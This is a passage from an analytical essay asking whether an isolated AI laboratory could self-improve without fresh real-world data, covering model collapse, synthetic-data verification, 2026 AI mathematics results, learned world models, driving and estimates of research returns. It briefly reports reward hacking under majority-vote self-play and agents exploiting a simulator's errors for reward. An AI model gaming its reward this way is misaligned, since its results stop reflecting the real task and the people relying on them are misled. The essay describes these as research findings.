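This is closer to creating useful data from nothing than anything in *Absolute Zero*, but the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings. Cowsik and colleagues also say that facts about a particular world still have to come from that world, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

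### Model collapse

Synthetic data once had a reputation for ruining models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when developers repeatedly train a model on its own unfiltered output, the output gradually becomes less varied and less like the real data. This is known as model collapse.

Chance alone can cause some of this. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly learns the proportions in its training data, there is a 37% chance that the first set of synthetic documents won't mention the disease. If that happens, no later model will learn about it. After five generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73%.

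Keeping the real data largely prevents this. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which errors stayed limited when developers added synthetic data to their existing data instead of replacing it. Mixing real data into each round of training also helped. David Rein's isolated laboratory would still have its archive of real data, so it could do both. But some of the studies found that models deteriorate without enough fresh real data, which the laboratory could not get.

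An intelligence explosion requires each model to be better than the last, not just no worse. Filtering synthetic data can achieve this. Yi and colleagues trained a small model to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own drawings. Without filtering, the drawings became almost unrecognisable. When a verifier removed the bad ones, the final drawings looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) mentions experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked better than the full human-written dataset.

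The improvement came from information that the verifier had and the model lacked. Yi and colleagues also showed mathematically, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually pulls the model's estimate towards the verifier's. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.6, the model's first estimate is 0.7, and the verifier favours data that fit 0.55. Filtering would first move the estimate towards 0.6, which is an improvement, and then past it to 0.55. A stricter verifier would change the speed, but the estimate would still end at 0.55.

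A proof checker doesn't have this kind of bias, but many self-play systems use weaker checks. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 treats the model's most common answer as correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, this method trains it to be wrong more often. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which majority voting helped at first, but prolonged training led to reward hacking and a sudden collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found that collapse is the normal outcome unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something real.

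### Mathematics in 2026

Generating answers and checking them should work best in mathematics, because proof checkers stay reliable on hard proofs. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns nineteenth-century equations that describe how fluids move and had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the speeds in the equations grow without limit in finite time.

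The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. In 88 hours, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. In the interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison roughly estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share would then be about $6.5 million, which fits OpenAI's figure.

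People chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When a smaller group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and told them about that solution. Its researchers later used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet.

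OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so it had some reason to think a solution was within reach. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that the pair were building on an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, although its solution to the frictionless problem was quite different. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

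GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. The dispute over credit bears on how much of the idea came from AI, not on whether the proof is correct.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed far less computation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of n variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that the exponent must grow in proportion to n, even for the best possible algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly.

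An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a computer-checked proof in Lean. The tokens would cost about $700 at the price Willison used, and Navier–Stokes took about 9,000 times as many. The 14 million may cover only the successful attempt, but the result shows that data beyond human level doesn't always have to cost millions of dollars per example.

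OpenAI refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time, with a proof in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem means what people think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the theorem and found that it correctly stated the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that was still enough to refute the hypothesis.

### What the mathematics shows about superintelligence

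These results show that AI can surpass the best human work in a field without making new measurements of the world. Nobody had to observe a fluid to find out whether the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, because the answer followed from the equations. Finding it took computing power and good ideas. The proofs also exceed Tom Davidson's human-quality ceiling, and laboratories can train later models on them.

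The models drew on existing mathematics as well as the rules of logic to reach these results. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, and OpenAI's agents could look up existing mathematics as they worked. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes most of the earlier progress in mathematics to better data. It notes that the developers of the model Qwen2.5-Math assembled up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic. Laboratories have also paid experts to write problems, solutions and grading rules.

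This doesn't count against Rein's argument, because the isolated laboratory would keep all the human mathematics and expert work it had already collected. But it makes mathematics a poor guide to fields with much less written material. It's unclear how far the models would have got if the supply of new expert data had stopped a few years earlier.

People also decided which problems were worth solving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. The convoluted theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment suggest a similar weakness. When the researchers removed both the Guide and the list of unsolved theorems, the model invented plenty of difficult problems, but practising on them worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

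Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces better models. If Patel is right, automated researchers could make a lot of progress by trying combinations of known ideas and keeping the ones that work.

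But checking that a method works in practice is harder than checking a proof. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm simply tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store. The proof checker correctly accepted the theorem, but the algorithm is no faster than brute force on any puzzle that anyone could give it. Similarly, a proof about a new training algorithm wouldn't show that it was useful, so a laboratory would still have to train models with it to find out.

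## Simulating parts of the world where answers cannot be checked quickly

There is no equivalent of a proof checker for running a shop, driving a taxi or treating a patient. Often the only reliable check is to try something and wait, and Rein's isolated laboratory can't do that outside its own data centre. It could instead build a simulator from its existing records and let its AI practise there. Herbie Bradley doubts this would work for most of the world. So far, the evidence on such simulators comes mainly from games, office software and cars.

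### Practising inside a learned simulator

A chess program can practise with the exact rules. In most other environments nobody can write the rules down, so developers train a world model to predict what will happen. An agent can then learn in five steps:

1. Collect records of situations, the actions someone took and what happened next.
2. Train a network to predict the next situation, and any reward, from the current situation and action.
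3. Let the agent try actions inside this network, where an imagined step costs only computing power.
4. Train the agent to prefer the actions that led to the most predicted reward.
5. Let the agent act in the real environment, add the results to the records and return to step 2.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, used all five steps to train a program to play Atari games. Before each move, the program picks several possible actions, predicts where each could lead and explores the promising ones further. It also reanalyzes its old experience with its latest world model to better estimate how good each past situation was.

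The program got about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its median score over 26 games was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11, sometimes by a huge margin.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
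| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The worst failures came in games where rewards are rare or take a long time to reach. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. A person can guess before starting that the chicken should cross the road. But if the program never gets it across, its records contain no reward, so its world model can't learn from them to predict one, and more imagined practice doesn't help.

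Large language models have this kind of background knowledge, and they now learn some unfamiliar games very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of new games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra also used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But these games respond immediately to every action, so they test how quickly a model can learn from feedback, not what it could learn without it.

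### Learning Minecraft from recordings

EfficientZero V2 still had to play the real games. Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, comes closer to meeting Rein's condition because it skips step 5 and learns entirely from recordings.

Its main test was to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version of Dreamer had found diamonds without any human data, but it learned by playing the actual game for up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

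In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings included video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and notes of events such as making a tool. The system learned to predict the next frame of video from the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise success, and finally practised inside its own world model.

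The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Another agent, which was built on a general vision and language model and only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The researchers gave Dreamer 4 the intermediate goals in the right order, so it didn't have to work out the overall plan.

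A success rate of 0.7% is very low, but practice in the simulator clearly made the agent better than imitation alone did, with no new data. Rein's argument depends on this sort of improvement. However, the agent had plenty of recordings to learn from. They add up to more than a year of full-time play, in a game where people had already done everything the agent needed to learn.

The world model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Still, a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model.

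Most video on the internet doesn't record the actions that produced it, so Hafner and colleagues also tested the model with the players' actions hidden in all but 100 hours of the recordings. It still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it was trained with all of them. In another test, they included actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world and used video alone for two regions that look very different. The model's predictions for those regions were about 80% as good as those of a model trained with all the actions.

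But when the researchers left out all video of one region, the Nether, the model's predictions there were poor. The archive's huge stock of video could therefore be very useful for simulating places and activities that people have filmed, even if nobody recorded what they were doing with their hands, but much less useful for simulating a factory that has never been filmed.

Robotics is an obvious use for this method because a half-trained robot can break things. Hafner and colleagues trained their world model on recordings of robots, and people could then make a simulated robot pick up objects or turn over a bowl. Practice inside Ctrl-World, the robot simulator that Jack Clark describes, even improved the performance of real robots.

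### How an agent exploits a simulator's errors

Training in a simulator rewards an agent for whatever the simulator predicts will work, including actions that would fail in reality. The agent therefore tends to find the simulator's errors that earn it the most reward.

Suppose a shop has always charged between $8 and $12 for a product. It sold 104 a day at $8, 100 at $10 and 96 at $12. A simple simulator fitted to these records would predict that each extra dollar reduces daily sales by two. Revenue would then be highest at $30, where the shop would sell 60 a day and take in $1,800, compared with $1,000 at $10. But if a rival sells the same product for $15, the real shop would sell almost nothing at $30.

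The simulator is accurate at every price the shop has tried but badly wrong at the price it recommends. This problem is general. If people had often taken the best action, their records would already show how well it works, and they would have little need for a simulation. A simulator fitted to old data has the least evidence about actions that nobody has tried, which are also the actions for which new data would be most valuable.

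Small errors build up as well. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the rest, only 37% of its 100-step predictions will be right to the end (0.99^100). Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far such errors can distort their program's estimate of how good a situation is. An error in an imagined situation can affect both the rewards predicted along the way and the value assigned to the final situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the 15 steps imagined by an earlier version of Dreamer may have been too many.

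An agent that also acts in the real environment can correct many of these errors. It tries the mistaken action, sees it fail and adds the failure to its records. The shop would find out within a day or two that hardly anyone pays $30. EfficientZero V2 can correct errors this way. Early in training, when its world model is poor, it also relies on real rewards instead of imagined ones.

An isolated laboratory would need other protections. Dreamer 4 has two:

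- Its training penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitating people.
- Its world model learned from a representative sample of the recordings. The part of the agent that imitates people learned from a selection of successful clips, but a world model trained on those would have predicted success too often.

The penalty can keep the AI from finding better actions. If a similar rule kept the shop's price between $8 and $12, the AI would choose $12 and the shop would take in $1,152 a day, 15% more than at $10, but the AI couldn't find out whether $14 would be better still. A laboratory could also train several simulators on the same records and avoid actions for which their predictions differ. This works only if the simulators make different mistakes. If they all extend the same straight line, $30 will look best in all of them.

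### Tasks that are easy to check but hard to repeat

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that an AI must be able to attempt it many times from the same starting point. A lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and see which succeed, but if it sent a thousand agents through the checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect and block them.

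Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in November 2025, saying that practice requires an environment that is "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to master computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites) than coding. It's usually easy to check whether an order went through. He also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data and how much of a model's working memory video takes up.

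*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, illustrates the difficulty. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, e-mails and bank records, while a new message changes what it needs to do. The developers built 31 imitation web services because real websites change their layout and block automated visitors. They also asked a language model to invent tasks, but it tended to produce unrealistic files, string together unrelated steps and leave ways to cheat the scoring. A small team of trained people ended up creating about 90% of the tasks.

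Models are good at short tasks. On the previous version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, the best system had reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Tasks in the new version take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In June, the best model in the developers' tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

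Progress since then has been quick. In September, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the partial credit on the tasks that work offline, taking about 40 minutes per task. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, with 41.7% of tasks fully completed, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. The next-highest completion rate on the leaderboard is 32%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

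The models in the June tests could generally find the right button, but they failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Practising the same checkout thousands of times might not fix these problems, so repeatability is probably only part of the explanation.

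Patel expects AI to master computer use fairly soon, once it can build accurate copies of common applications. He is more worried about tasks such as starting a company, winning a court case, making money on the markets or helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times, changing one decision each time, to learn which decisions mattered.

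### "Dreaming"

Patel proposes "dreaming" as a remedy, though he calls it much more speculative than the other methods he discusses. After seeing a little of a real job, an AI would use a large amount of computing power to build a simulation of it. The AI would practise in the simulation, try other strategies and update its parameters with whatever worked. Patel cites EfficientZero as a precedent, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one.

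If dreaming worked, a laboratory could use computing power to generate experience in almost any field, which would greatly strengthen Rein's argument. But Patel's AI starts with recent experience from a real workplace and later returns to work there. An isolated laboratory would have to dream about workplaces it knew only from the archive, and couldn't test the results on the job. The unrealistic tasks in the *OSWorld 2.0* project also suggest that, as of mid-2026, language models were not yet good at inventing workplaces without help.

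The catch-22 that Transformer describes also applies to dreaming, but it isn't absolute. A rough simulation might teach an AI enough to build a better simulation, if the archive contains something to check each version against.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that resembles one half of dreaming. One AI agent invented practice tasks in unfamiliar software, a second attempted them and a third checked the results. The second agent kept notes on what it learned, and practised a wide range of tasks before concentrating on difficult ones. On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, practice raised the partial score from 72.0% to 79.0% and the share of tasks fully completed from 37.8% to 42.7%. On another benchmark, the partial score rose by only about one point.

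The agents practised in the real software rather than in a simulation they had built. The agent that invented the exercises could also see the instructions for the test task, so the practice was closer to preparing for that task than to general training. The result counts somewhat against another of Patel's claims, that an AI can't acquire new skills by writing notes to itself. He compares this to learning the saxophone by reading a previous beginner's notes, but notes may be more useful for learning to use spreadsheets than for learning an instrument.

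### Self-driving cars

Driving is probably the best test of simulation outside games, because companies have worked on it for many years with plenty of money and data. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software. If a person drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime, Waymo's total equals nearly 300 lifetimes of driving and Tesla's equals more than 14,000.

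Both companies also train their software in learned simulators. Waymo's simulator is based on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, and generates the images and laser measurements that a car's sensors would produce. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, but a teenager learns to drive with far less practice. People disagree about why self-driving cars have taken so long.

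Most miles driven are uneventful, and the dangerous situations that matter most hardly ever appear in recordings. A simulator can make a known danger common, so the software can practise avoiding a child in the road a million times. It helps less with dangers that nobody thought to include and that the recordings don't suggest. It also can't show how often a rare event happens in reality.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whose case study Transformer describes, say that safety limits each round of learning. AlphaZero could lose millions of games while it learned, but a car company can't let a half-trained system crash into people.

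Testing is slow too. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 250 million miles would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of none would be about 5% (e^−3). So even a fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive about 250 million miles before its makers could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was below average. At five million miles a week, that would take almost a year, and a major change to the software could mean starting again. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, but only if these are a good guide to fatal crashes.

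**Small onboard computers.** The network that drives a Tesla has to run on the car's own computer, which can hold only a small fraction of the parameters of a leading language model. If this is the main constraint, neither more recordings nor a better simulator would help much, and the slow progress in self-driving is little evidence of a data shortage. A company could test this by comparing how the onboard network and a much larger one drive in simulation.

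More than one of these explanations could be true, and the mileage figures can't show how much each contributed. Rare events and safety testing would both be problems for an isolated laboratory, because they require access to the real world even with a good simulator. But driving is unusually dangerous. Mistakes in a draft contract are rarely fatal, and a person can review the draft before they do any harm. The history of self-driving is therefore a reasonable guide to how long it might take to automate surgery or the running of a power grid, but it is probably too pessimistic for most office work.

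### Weather, elections, markets and medicines

Weather forecasting shows how much a computer can sometimes learn from old measurements. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 snapshots. It outperformed the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures in its tests. Training it required no new experiments on the atmosphere, because people had already collected the underlying measurements for other purposes.

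The weather suits this method very well because the same physics applies every day, the atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts, and the records contain the right answer for every past day. An isolated laboratory could build an excellent forecasting model from those records, but it would still need this week's measurements to predict next Tuesday's weather, because a forecast has to start from the current state of the atmosphere.

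Elections provide far less data. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, the early ones under very different conditions. An AI could also study local elections, opinion polls and campaign histories, and these might make it a good adviser. But the records show only the campaigns that candidates ran, and opponents react to whatever a new candidate does.

Markets produce an enormous amount of data, but a record of past prices doesn't show how other traders would have responded if the AI had been trading too. A profitable pattern also tends to disappear once enough people trade on it. Practising on old prices can therefore make a strategy look much better than it is, as the shop's simulator did with a price of $30.

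A patient's body, like the weather, doesn't react to forecasts about it, but the results of a medicine can take a long time to appear. Transformer suggests that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. For drugs that people already take, old patient records could shorten the wait, but they can also lead to wrong predictions. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, it will appear to make people ill unless the records also show how sick the patients were beforehand. For a drug that nobody has taken, there are no patient results, so a simulator would have to predict its effects from chemistry, animal experiments and similar drugs.

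## Whether the better algorithm can be found without new data

If a laboratory had an algorithm that could learn nursing and politics from its existing data, it would have little need to simulate hospitals or elections. Rein's thought experiment assumes that the laboratory is given such an algorithm. An isolated laboratory would have to find it using the chips, data and AI researchers it already had.

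That search would speed up or gradually stall depending largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Existing estimates of r come from years when laboratories were also collecting more data, so they may be too high for a laboratory that has stopped collecting it.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought does this for algorithms of all kinds. The median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, a crude stand-in for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises treating with great caution.

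Forethought's 2025 report also collects central estimates that Epoch AI made for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Each estimate is uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so self-improvement might fizzle even in this field.

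The reinforcement learning estimate concerns data instead of computing power, so it is the closest published estimate of r_D, the rate at which research reduces the need for data. If r_D is 1.6, cutting the data requirement tenfold takes about 4.2 times as much cumulative research (10^(1/1.6)), which a fast-growing AI workforce could probably supply. A related analysis found that the data needed to reach a given score on Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months. But a program learning Atari collects its own experience by playing, and reducing the data needed to learn a profession from old documents may be much harder.

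Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is an r of 1 to 4. This range partly reflects improvements that the efficiency figures miss, such as models gaining entirely new abilities. Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It relies on judgement both for this reduction and for its allowance for the missed improvements.

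Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article on software progress, thinks some estimates of r use too low a rate of progress. They assume efficiency improves threefold a year, while Ho's best guess is tenfold. Because r depends on the number of doublings, switching to Ho's figure alone would multiply r by about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3). Ho still came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, because of what seems to have caused the progress.

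### How much past progress came from data

Researchers often call any improvement that more computing power doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, objects to the term, claiming that a large fraction of this progress, though certainly not all, is progress in data. Millidge argues that few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect, and that the main one, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, depended heavily on good datasets.

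Ho finds Millidge's point about synthetic data the most persuasive. Training a small model on a larger one's output can save a lot of computing power. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing power to train. But someone had to train the larger model first, and the usual accounting leaves out the computing power that took. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model has no larger model to copy.

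Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test, the one Patel later cited in his answers to critics. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, then scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

Training on the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Using the 2025 model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain.

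That percentage is less precise than it looks. Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the 2025 recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as those from 2019 (1.57 times a year for six years). The largest training runs in the comparison also used only 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a 10^26-operation run.

Better data may matter less at the frontier. Careful filtering helps small models more because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality data. A laboratory training a large model that filtered too strictly would also have to repeat the remaining data dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also exist to stop enormous training runs from breaking down, and an experiment with small runs doesn't measure that benefit.

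Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho's article discusses at length. They compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

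Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. Measured progress could therefore be fast mostly because laboratories are using a few old discoveries at ever larger scales. At 10^23 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' figures work out to an improvement of 2.23 times a year, far below Ho's tenfold guess.

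The extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, so the 20,000 figure is uncertain. Ho also points out that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. Ho suspects that both explanations are partly right but isn't sure that either fits the numbers.

Algorithms also show signs of becoming more important. Millidge writes that large laboratories had started adopting bigger changes to model design in 2025, and that an optimizer called Muon was beginning to displace the standard one. These examples give some support to Rein's side, although Millidge doesn't estimate how much they contributed.

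### Improvements that need scale

If an algorithm helps only in larger training runs, its benefit shrinks when the stock of chips stops growing. In his September report, Tom Davidson treats this as a more serious threat than a shortage of data. Forethought suggests in the report that progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant, which would halve r and could easily prevent an explosion.

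By late November he was less worried. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of the correction depends on how companies measure their progress. He uses invented numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25.
2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times.
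3. With only 10^25 operations, the 2026 algorithms would produce a weaker model, which the 2025 algorithms could match with 2.5 × 10^25. The gain at a constant scale is therefore 2.5 times.

In this example, the correction lowers r by about 24% (1 − ln 2.5 / ln 3.3), which is much less than half. That could still matter if r were only slightly above 1.

Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier. Published estimates of r often cover much longer periods. Epoch AI's figure for language models covers 2012 to 2023, when training runs grew enormously, so its bias could be larger than in his example. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

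Davidson classifies this as a shortage of chips, but it also involves data. Larger training runs normally use more text, and following the Chinchilla rule meant training a model of a given size on more text. An isolated laboratory could follow the rule only if its archive held enough text.

### How losing new data would change r

Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubled four times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, so r is 2. If one of those four doublings came from newly collected data, only three would have happened without it, and r would fall to 1.5.

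More generally, if a share s of past progress came from newly collected data, r falls to (1 − s)r, which stays above 1 only if s is less than 1 − 1/r.

| Original r | Largest share of progress from new data that still allows acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |

The calculation assumes that the laboratory's other research would continue unchanged. In practice, the laboratory could move the people and AI systems that had managed data collection to other projects, which would make the loss somewhat smaller.

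Data that AI makes doesn't count in s. When AI researchers write exercises, build environments or generate solutions, the data comes from their own research effort and the laboratory's chips, so an isolated laboratory could keep making it. Making it would use some of the laboratory's computing power. The laboratory would lose only data from outside, such as new expert demonstrations, customers' sessions and environments that human engineers build.

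Better filtering doesn't count as new data either, which greatly changes how we should read Patel and Han's experiment. If the whole 66% had come from new data, r would have to start above 2.9 for progress to accelerate. But Dwarkesh Podcast notes that most of the text collections they tested are selections from Common Crawl, a single large archive of web pages. Much of the improvement came from choosing better pages from this existing archive.

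Patel draws the same conclusion in his November discussion of objections. He says the main improvements in public training text came from better filtering and better ways of making synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can work on without being experts in anything else. The experiment supports his point about filtering but didn't examine synthetic data, a limitation stated in the written account.

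Ryan Greenblatt, whom that account also cites, adds that automated researchers could test many such improvements by trial and error. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best. So if AI is good at this kind of work, the discovery that progress was "mostly data" might even make an intelligence explosion more plausible.

Filtering will eventually stop helping, though, because once a laboratory has picked out the best pages, picking again gains very little. The share s doesn't account for these diminishing returns, which would gradually lower r as the archive's easy improvements ran out.

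The experiment also covered only pre-training. Much of AI's progress over the past two years came from reinforcement learning, and laboratories spend most of their data-buying effort on that stage, paying experts and environment builders. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of s for reinforcement learning, and it could be well above 17%. In that case, an r of 1.2 would be too low for an intelligence explosion without outside data, unless AI could take over the experts' work.

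### Whether research can replace data

The formula for (1 − s)r treats data and research as separate contributions that add up. But they might depend on each other, so that a thousand times as many researchers would get little done without new data. Economists measure how easily more of one input can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution.

Rein and Bradley disagree largely about how easily research can replace new data (the elasticity of substitution). A perfect algorithm would mean that research had replaced new data completely, but research is a poor replacement if Bradley is right that much of the world can't be simulated. Rein's own remark in January that data might be highly complementary to research labour implies a low elasticity.

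A standard formula makes the consequences clearer. Let R be research effort, D the supply of new real-world data and Y the pace of progress, each set to 1 at the start. If the two inputs have equal shares, then

Y = (½R^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Research can replace data almost perfectly when the exponent ρ is near 1, and hardly at all when ρ is very negative. The table shows how the pace of progress changes if D stays at 1 and only research effort grows.

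| Research effort multiplied by | Pace if ρ is close to 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 2 |

With a negative exponent, R^ρ shrinks towards zero as research effort grows, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and 2 if ρ is −1. Exponents of 0 and −0.2 give similar results for a tenfold increase in research, so we might not be able to tell from today's experience which is right, even though they lead to very different outcomes later.

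If progress could speed up to at most twice its original pace, that would rule out anything like an intelligence explosion. A limit of 32 times is harder to interpret. Progress couldn't accelerate forever, and it would slow down again as good ideas got harder to find. But at 32 times the original pace, a year of progress takes about 11 days, so a laboratory could make a lot of progress before the slowdown mattered.

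Even without a limit, research on its own would be less effective. If ρ is close to zero, the pace grows only as the square root of research effort, so r would have to be above 2 for self-improvement to accelerate.

These exponents are illustrations too. The published estimates concern how well research labour can replace computing power, and there's no obvious reason data should have the same exponent. Every experiment needs chips, but a laboratory can run thousands of experiments on the same data. That suggests data would be easier to do without, at least in AI research.

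The formula also depends on D meaning data from outside. If AI learns to produce good substitutes for expert demonstrations, research is replacing data and the exponent is higher. Sceptics therefore need a reason why AI couldn't make most of the useful data itself.

### Whether inventing the algorithm takes data

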